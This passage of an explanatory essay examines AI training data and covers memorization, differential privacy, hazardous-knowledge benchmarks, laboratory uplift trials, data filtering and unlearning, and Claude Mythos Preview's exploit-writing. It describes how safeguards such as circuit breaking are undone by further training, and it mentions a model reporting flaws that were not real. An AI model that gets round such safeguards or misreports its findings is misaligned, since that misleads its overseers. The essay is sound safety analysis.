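These results are consistent with both the guarantee and Google's finding. A passage that appears five times in the Pile may appear many more times in VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens, and the guarantee weakens with every copy. The two measured rates differ mainly because Google sampled ordinary training text, while Diwan and colleagues chose repeated passages.

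### What the guarantee costs

Limiting the effect of each sequence also makes it harder to learn rare facts that are useful and harmless. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, which has about as many weights. The gap was proportionally smaller on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions, where VaultGemma scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 1B scored 61.0%. Google describes VaultGemma's overall usefulness as similar to that of models from about five years earlier.

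*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the factual accuracy of text written by VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B. VaultGemma averaged 43.2% on AI topics and 39.5% on science topics, while Gemma 3 1B averaged 51.9% and 50.4%.

Some of these differences may have other causes. Gemma 3 was trained partly to imitate a larger model, while VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe. But a large loss on trivia is to be expected if rare facts depend on a few documents. The training program cannot distinguish facts that are harmless to reveal, such as the opening date of a library, from those that are not, such as Corrigan's phone number. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a similar loss in fine-tuning, where differential privacy removed most of the improvement.

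Using differential privacy only in fine-tuning would take less compute than using it throughout training, but would protect only the fine-tuning data. Google warns that calling such a model private could create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorized personal information in pretraining.

### How data protection authorities treat models

European data protection law covers personal data, so whether it applies to a trained model depends partly on whether the model contains any. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models do not, because they store tokens and numerical relationships between them rather than information about identifiable people. On this view, Corrigan could still use her legal rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and the developer would still have to train the model lawfully, but her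 rights would not apply to the model itself.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so authorities must assess each model individually. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

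A low memorization rate would help a developer meet these conditions, but would not be enough. A phone number is personal data whatever sentence it appears in. For an open model, further training may also be one of the means that people are likely to use. Google DeepMind advertises *VaultGemma* on its product page as helping to ensure privacy compliance. The model's guarantee is strong evidence about details that appear in one sequence, but an authority would also have to consider details that appear in many.

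Hamburg's argument depends on how a model stores information, while the Board's conditions depend mostly on what people can extract from it. The Board's approach fits the experimental evidence better. Nobody can find Corrigan's number by reading the model's weights, but that doesn't protect her if the model supplies it on request. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* goes further and describes existing privacy frameworks, including the EU's main data protection law, as fundamentally incompatible with such models.

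### The risk that a low rate does limit

A low memorization rate still matters because recitation has exposed people's private information. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers used only prompts to extract training text, including contact details, from GPT-2 and a commercial chatbot. If one model recites training text in 1% of its outputs and another in 0.01%, someone who collects a million outputs from each will get about 10,000 recited passages from the first and 100 from the second. A lower rate also makes users less likely to come across someone's private details by accident.

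Ghosh and colleagues argue that memorization rates overstate the privacy threat because many recited strings are predictable. This argument is weak for phone numbers, which are hard to predict.

A low rate should reassure Corrigan less if her details have spread widely. If her number appears only on her own page, her risk is probably small, because models seldom reproduce text verbatim when it appeared only once in their training data, and they often fail to recall rare facts. If 99 directories list it, she would learn more from asking the model for it in several ways than from the rate.

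## Does dangerous text in the training data mean that the model can help cause harm?

Instructions for making something dangerous are useful only to someone who can carry them out, so a test of dangerous help has to measure what a person could do with a model's answer as well as what the model reveals. A privacy test needs to measure only what the model reveals, because a stranger can use a phone number as soon as the model supplies it.

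### From a document to a person's success

Even if a model's training data included a scientific paper on a dangerous virus, or the model can quote from the paper, it would have to do more to help someone make a weapon. It would have to recall the relevant content when asked and turn it into instructions that suit the person's equipment and account for their mistakes. The person would then have to make the instructions work.

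Memorization, recall and skill can each fail. Llama 3.1 70B memorized almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, although the book was in its training data, and even the strongest models often fail to recall facts they have stored. Fable 5 could not match the results of a training method even when it had the paper describing the method. Even with all of Ilse Corrigan's page, a person could still break a clock.

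If the person depends on the model for the content of the paper, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(recall) × P(usable instructions | recall) × P(person succeeds | usable instructions)

If we invent probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for illustration, their product is 4.5%. If the same person would have had a 4% chance with only a search engine, the model has added half a percentage point. Researchers call this difference uplift. Measuring it requires comparing a group of people who have the model with a group who don't, much as measuring counterfactual memorization requires comparing models trained with and without a document.

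A model could also be dangerous without having seen the paper. The models in Ruis and colleagues' study learned to calculate slopes from pages that didn't contain the answers, and a model might similarly work out part of a hazardous procedure from ordinary biology texts.

### Multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known public test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, each with four options. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous information, is closely related to it or is one component of it. Experts removed anything they considered sensitive.

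Li and colleagues tested whether the harmless questions are a good guide to the dangerous ones, using 122 biology questions that they had removed from the public set as too sensitive. Each of two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after a procedure meant to make it forget hazardous knowledge. This is reasonable evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for knowledge of more sensitive facts, but not for the ability to use those facts.

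Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but they caution that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon would require. The inference from a low score is fairly strong, since a model that cannot pick the right answer from four options is unlikely to produce it without seeing them. The caution about high scores follows from the multiple-choice format, which does not even test factual recall.

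High scores are now common. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick answered 86.4% of the biology questions correctly and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered 86.3%. Code World Model, which its developers built for programming, answered 78.1%. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, and *k* is the share of answers it knows, then

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

so 78.1% corresponds to knowing about 71% of the answers. When a programming model knows that much, a high score says little about which models could help someone in a laboratory.

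### Troubleshooting a failed experiment

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, comes closer to measuring practical skill. Virologists wrote its questions, which cover laboratory methods and experiments that had gone wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a recent model, the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Most of the questions include images, and Beam's developers used only the 107 that do not.

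Answers in this format are much harder to guess than WMDP's. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). With five statements, a random answer would be right about one time in 32.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. The model also outscored 94% of the individual virologists. However, all-or-nothing scoring can make a moderate difference look large. If every question had five statements and each judgement were independent, judging 85% of statements correctly would give a score of about 44% (0.85⁵),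 and judging 74% correctly would give about 22% (0.74⁵).

This test measures skill more directly than WMDP does, because a model usually has to apply what it knows to the case in the question. But the question describes the problem and supplies the possible explanations to choose from, while a person working in the lab has to notice the problem first.

A model may also be able to answer some troubleshooting questions from memory. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used 108 questions made by adding serious errors to published laboratory protocols. Each question describes the result and asks how to fix the protocol. A model could answer by working out what the error would do to the experiment, or by remembering the original protocol and spotting the difference.

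None of these tests involves a person trying to get something done. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning for routine genetic engineering, acknowledges that it does not directly measure whether a model improves results in the lab.

### Novices at a computer

The first controlled trials found that language models gave people little extra help. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 improved written answers about biological threats at most slightly compared with the internet alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. In an exercise by the research organization RAND, plans made with a language model were not significantly more viable than plans made without one.

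Zhang and colleagues found much more with the models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them computer-based tasks from eight tests. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked under only one of these conditions.

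Zhang and colleagues report that, for three of the tests, participants with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose on these tests from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times.

| Test | Novices without models | Novices with models | Experts without models |
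|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | |

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' relative ability. On a fourth test, which covered molecular biology, experts did better than novices who used models.

The last row is the most informative about what the models contributed. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone who took that test the scientific paper it was based on, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. They suggest that the task had changed from finding the right literature to interpreting a paper. If so, much of the uplift on other tests may have come from models supplying knowledge that novices could not find themselves. The evidence is limited, because the researchers accidentally left out part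 of the instructions for this test and some models refused to help.

On the molecular biology test, novices using models scored 25.3%, while models alone scored 49.2%. A model's own score can therefore overstate what an inexperienced person will achieve with it, even when the whole task is done on a screen.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. 77 were randomly given access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off. Participants had objectives, a fully equipped laboratory and a supply list that included irrelevant items, but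 no protocols and no teacher.

The main measure was whether participants completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

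The interval is wide because so few people finished. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the other group's.

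Completion requires success at all three tasks, so the completion rate can be low even when each task is manageable. If people had a 40% chance at each task, only 6.4% would complete all three (0.4³). If a model raised each chance to 50%, the completion rate would almost double, to 12.5%. A modest benefit at each task could make a large difference to the completion rate, but a trial of this size could easily miss it.

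The results for parts of the work do suggest a modest benefit. People with language models succeeded more often in cell culture (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of people without) and finished about six days sooner, though the difference in success just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to language models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

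The trial left out some obstacles that a real attempt would involve and added others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten novices were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who used ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The pilot is far too small to settle the matter, because even if the model had made no difference, random assignment would have produced a gap at least that large in its favour about 26% of the time.

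### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

One explanation for the gap between computer and laboratory results is that much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and find it hard to put into words. Corrigan's page cannot convey how freely a healthy wheel moves under a fingertip. A model cannot have learned such knowledge from text if nobody has written it down, even if it can recite every protocol perfectly.

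Several findings fit this explanation. Participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like. Over the eight weeks, participants who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Professional scientists may have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps less in the laboratory.

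In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak replied on behalf of SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that writes tests for AI developers, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques such as measuring small volumes of liquid within days under supervision, or weeks alone, but that learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but deny that basic laboratory skill is one, and point out that thousands of students, including high-school students, enter a genetic engineering competition every year.

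The trial supports them on basic skills. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye from a mentor. But more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded. This is evidence that the barrier is lower than many assumed, but not that models lower it.

A second reply is that many participants failed because the models gave them bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents a reanalysis of the DNA assembly task by SecureBio and RAND, based on participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Participants began the task by choosing materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having requested the right materials, but many of them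 had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 people succeeded.

| Starting point | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 56 people who had requested the right materials | 12 | 21% |
| 29 people who used the right materials and method | 12 | 41% |

Among all 60 people who requested materials, hands-on work appears to stop four in five. Among the 29 who chose correctly, it stops about three in five, and bad choices at the computer stopped many of the others. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same 41% rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is probably too optimistic, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis lowers the estimated role of practical skill but doesn't eliminate it, because 17 of the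 29 still failed with a workable plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis concluding that current models can accurately guide a user through a complete procedure for recovering a virus. In an early version of the Los Alamos study, a form of ChatGPT that took video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem. Machines may also replace some of the manual work. In three experiments described by Chan and colleagues, programs written by an OpenAI model directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly.

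Models' judgement is improving less clearly than their advice. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real points in drug discovery and genomics research, withheld what the laboratory did next, and asked for the next step. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but had not used it. The agents therefore struggled with skill rather than recall, and with the expert judgement that Jia and colleagues consider hardest for novices to acquire.

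On this evidence, the need for unwritten knowledge slows novices down, but it is a poor reason to assume that a model is safe. Better advice could prevent the mistakes people make before they pick up any equipment, and practice could prevent many of the others. How much current models would help is unknown, because the newest model in either laboratory trial dates from August 2025. In an account published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the larger trial's senior authors says the trial cost $1.9 million, similar to the cost of developing a leading biology benchmark. Time was the greater obstacle, since the trial took four people more than a year.

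## Does removing dangerous text remove the dangerous ability?

Deleting dangerous documents before training is stronger evidence that a model can't help anyone cause harm than showing that the finished model can't recite them. A model that can't repeat a laboratory protocol may still have learned its contents, or be able to work out the steps. When Merullo and colleagues deleted parts of a model that mattered mainly for recitation, it recited very little but did about as well as before on logic.

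Data filtering, which means removing chosen material before training, gives better grounds for confidence because a model can't learn from a document it never had. But it may learn the same thing from other documents. Suppose a developer deletes every page about clocks. The model will probably not know Ilse Corrigan's phone number or what a mainspring does, but it might still give good advice about a stopped clock, because pages about sewing machines and bicycles also explain that old oil thickens and how to find a seized part.

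### Removing data, removing what it taught and suppressing outputs

Researchers call methods that are supposed to make a model forget something "machine unlearning". In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that the term covers aims that need different methods.

Removing data means deleting particular documents and training a new model without them. This is expensive, but the deleted documents cannot have affected the new model's weights.

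Removing what a model inferred from its data is much harder. A model learns patterns that no single document contains, which Bogen and colleagues call latent information. A developer can delete a particular paper on designing viruses, but the general idea of how to make a toxic molecule is spread across many texts, and nobody has a list of the ones the model learned it from. If the developer deleted too few, the model would still learn the idea, and deleting enough to be sure might also remove much of its knowledge of chemistry.

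A developer can suppress a model's outputs on a topic by training the model further to avoid it, or by adding a separate program that checks answers before the user sees them. Both methods make the knowledge less likely to appear but leave it in the model.

Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee achieving another. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contained no unlicensed Disney pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because the licensed images included people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, deleting everything about Corrigan would not stop a model from inferring something about her health from details a user typed in.

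These examples show that removing data can fail to prevent an output, but not how often it fails or how much ability is left when it partly works. Researchers have to compare models trained with and without the material to find that out.

### Filtering out whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without documents about biology that someone might misuse. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a specialist list. The strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the data in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A gentler filter passed them to a classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

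O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on those questions, so they discarded the ones that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which they measured the probability the model gave to each answer separately, without showing it the options together, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

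| Filter | Options shown together | Answers scored separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then gentle in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, which hides the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they did almost as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. When they could see the options, they still scored 35.4%, about 10 points above chance. After a correction for guessing, that score corresponds to knowing 14% of the answers, compared with 24% for the unfiltered model, which scored 43.0%.

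Even that 14% may not reflect knowledge. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents they had filled with false biology, hoping to make the models more ignorant. The models' scores often rose, probably because the false documents made them familiar enough with the language of biology to spot plausible answers. So the test measures both recognition of facts and some skill at taking tests.

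Filtering also remained effective through further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues added to finished models could withstand. This is good evidence that filtering prevented the models from storing the facts, because a model that had stored them and only learned not to output them should have recovered much sooner.

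Anthropic published a similar study in the same month, with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, code or prose. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's margin over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which left two-thirds of that margin in place.

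Even the unfiltered model knew only about 12% of the answers by the same calculation, whereas a model that scores 86%, as some recent ones do, knows about 81%. The study shows that a filter can remove some hazardous knowledge using few resources, but it is weak evidence about what filtering would do to a leading model.

Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers, and a large model following written instructions was the best at identifying harmful documents in a test set. But when they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained without any filter. The test documents came from a language model, and real web pages probably looked different. A developer who reports that a filter catches 95% of harmful test documents has therefore not shown that it reduces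 the trained model's hazardous knowledge.

### When the prompt supplies the information

Chen and colleagues left open what would happen if a user supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They asked the questions both without the abstract that contained the answer (closed-book) and with it (open-book).

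Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book version. Filtering had removed facts without harming the models' ability to read about them. Merullo and colleagues' edited model showed the same pattern. This pattern matters in practice because many models can now search the web, so the user may not need to find the text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. The trial of novices working at computers partly supports this, since access to models stopped helping on the one test where everyone had the relevant paper. The open-book experiment can't settle the point, because a non-expert could easily answer its questions after reading the abstract. A harder test would be to give the model several papers and ask it for something that none of them states, such as why a particular experiment failed.

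Suppressing outputs can help where filtering does not. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal calculations. Models with this safeguard did badly on the open-book questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But later training quickly undid the safeguard, though it did not undo the effect of filtering. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood every attack.

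### Filtering single words

If a filter can only delete whole documents, removing a dangerous sentence also removes everything around it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. A token-level filter could remove Corrigan's phone number from her page and leave her repair instructions.

Removing dangerous text may not remove the ability, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from short French phrases in some of its English training documents. A filter that deleted only French documents would have missed those phrases, and deleting every document that contained one would have removed a lot of English.

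Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show any. They wanted to keep medical knowledge out of the models while preserving knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training data. In one method, the training program left these tokens out of the loss, so the model received them as input but did not learn to predict them. In the other, it also replaced each one with a blank marker.

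Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. It would need about 1/7,000 of the compute used to train their largest model with blanked tokens, and about 1/30 of the compute used to train a model with whole documents removed. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

These figures describe how well the models predict medical text. A filter that stops a model from learning to predict medical words will obviously raise the loss on that text, so the other tests are more informative. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked to write answers to common health questions, those trained with token filtering were right at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One wrote that bone cysts were "a type of bacteria".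 Biology scores fell slightly, and scores on other subjects did not change.

The written answers test factual recall, and some of the exam questions describe a patient and require the model to apply what it knows, so these results are better evidence of lost ability than a WMDP score alone. But the filter targeted all of medicine. A developer who wanted to remove only the dangerous part of virology would need a much more precise filter, and Rathi and Radford describe filtering as a blunt instrument. They did not test what the models could do with medical text in the prompt, but they cite O'Brien and colleagues' result as a reason not to rely on filtering alone.

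They also point out that their classifier finds tokens about medicine, while they want to remove whatever makes a model good at medicine. For instance, a filter searching for the answers to Ruis and colleagues' slope problems would have kept the short program that showed how to calculate them.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

All these filters depend on finding the right text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tolerates some mistakes. It lets the model learn the unwanted material but confines it to weights that can be deleted afterwards.

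Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They reserved a small group of weights in each layer. For articles labelled as biology, they updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. For the rest, they updated all the weights as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

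The method tolerates missed labels because the reserved weights become specialized. Once they hold most of the model's knowledge of biology, training on an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the material to remove. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas a filter would have let all of it through.

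On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than filtering did for the same quality on other subjects, but it used about 5% more compute. The only evidence is the models' losses, because the models were too small for a test like WMDP. A higher loss on biology articles shows that the model predicts them worse, but not which facts it has lost or whether it could still reason about an experiment. Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, a user could supply the missing information in the prompt.

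*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) tries to remove hazardous knowledge from an already trained model. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of many sub-networks, called experts. The method moves hazardous knowledge into particular experts and then deletes them. Shilov and colleagues' training rule was not enough by itself, because it kept new hazardous knowledge out of the original experts but did not remove what they already held. The model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the deletion. The full method, which adds two mechanisms for drawing out the old knowledge, left less of it behind.

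The same experiments illustrate the difference between removal and suppression. The method ends with a cleanup step, and running that step without deleting the experts also suppressed the model's answers to WMDP. But the model then kept its knowledge of neighbouring subjects, which it lost when the researchers deleted the experts. A developer who looked only at WMDP could have mistaken suppression for removal. Losing the neighbouring subjects is also a drawback, since they have many harmless uses.

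### The case for filtering scarce knowledge

Filtering is most promising when the hazard depends on specific facts that few documents contain. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why it worked in their experiments. Filtering out toxic language has been less successful, and models trained on the filtered text were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because insulting someone requires no precise knowledge.

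Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier can catch 98% of hazardous biology documents, though 56% of the documents it flags at that setting are harmless. If a fact appears in five documents and the classifier's mistakes are independent, the classifier removes all five about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). If the fact appears in 10,000 documents, about 200 survive. Kandpal and colleagues found that models are worse at recalling rare facts, so even an imperfect filter may leave too few documents containing a rare fact for a model to learn it.

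In the invented example, a person depends on a model for the content of a dangerous paper. A filter that cut the model's chance of recalling the paper from 90% to 10% would lower the person's chance of success from 4.5% to 0.5%. If the person then obtained the paper and typed it in, the model would not need to recall it, and the chance of success would be 5%. The benefit of filtering therefore depends on how hard the paper is to get.

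Filtering is especially useful for open models, because the developer can't monitor how people use them or take them back. Someone who wanted to teach the model what was filtered out would need suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be expensive. Even the WMDP questions and documents, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a model doesn't have to understand a danger to refuse to help with it, contrary to one objection to removing dangerous text. They trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. It apparently only had to distinguish unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones. The models trained with whole documents removed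 did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Legitimate researchers could still have access to the knowledge. A developer could release a filtered model to everyone and give trusted users a complete one. Shilov and colleagues' method would produce both from a single training run, because deleting the reserved weights turns the complete model into the filtered one.

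Nobody has published a comparable test on a leading model. The largest filtered model of publicly known size in these studies had 6.9 billion weights. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from a few examples that the filter missed or that were in the prompt.

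### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

Relying on filtering is hardest to justify for abilities that grow out of general skill. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of organizations instead of releasing it publicly, because it was so good at finding software flaws and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws). Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and they attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

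Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times.

They also had the model search for flaws that nobody had reported, to rule out memory of known ones. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw depended on two mistakes in the code, the first of which was usually harmless alone. Finding it is evidence of skill, as proving an unsolved problem in mathematics would be. The model may well have remembered similar mistakes in other programs, and it must have known a lot about how operating systems work.

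It is hard to say which text a filter should have removed. A developer could delete articles about hacking, but the model would still learn from ordinary code how programs work and how they fail. Deleting the code too would make the model useless to programmers. Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both exploiting and repairing software flaws.

Anthropic's account is not a controlled experiment, because the company has not described a version of Mythos Preview trained without writing about computer security. Anthropic did not aim for this ability, but the training data may still have contained lessons in it, since the web has many descriptions of past attacks. Filtering out those descriptions might have weakened the model's exploits, even if it could not have removed the underlying skill, but nobody outside the company can tell how much weaker they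 would have been.

The user also has to do less than in biology. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. These are anecdotes without a comparison group, but they show why the laboratory trials are a poor guide to this risk. A novice with a good protocol still has to grow the cells, while Mythos Preview can write and test an exploit without help.

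### How large the gain was

Critics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about writing exploits and finding flaws.

For exploits, the review combined about fifteen security tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The review therefore supports the claim in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that Mythos Preview's exploit writing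 is a step-change.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the organizations may have found more partly because they searched more. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real.

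Steady progress by more than one company could mean that hacking ability comes with general ability or, more simply, that several companies were training their models on security tasks. Epoch AI measured how good the models were, not why, so its review doesn't show which explanation is right. But if the trend continues, other models will reach the level of Mythos Preview within months, whether or not their developers intend to build a hacking tool.

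### Can a developer hold back a general skill?

According to ITPro, Anthropic said that while training Opus 4.7, the next model it released, it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The blogger thezvi reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, although its general abilities had improved.

That is some evidence that a developer can hold back one skill while others advance, which would weaken the case that hacking ability always follows general ability. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had also trained Opus 4.7 without those efforts and published the difference, because the model was less capable than Mythos Preview overall and might have been worse at hacking anyway. Anthropic also added safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests, but these suppress outputs without removing whatever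 skill the model has.
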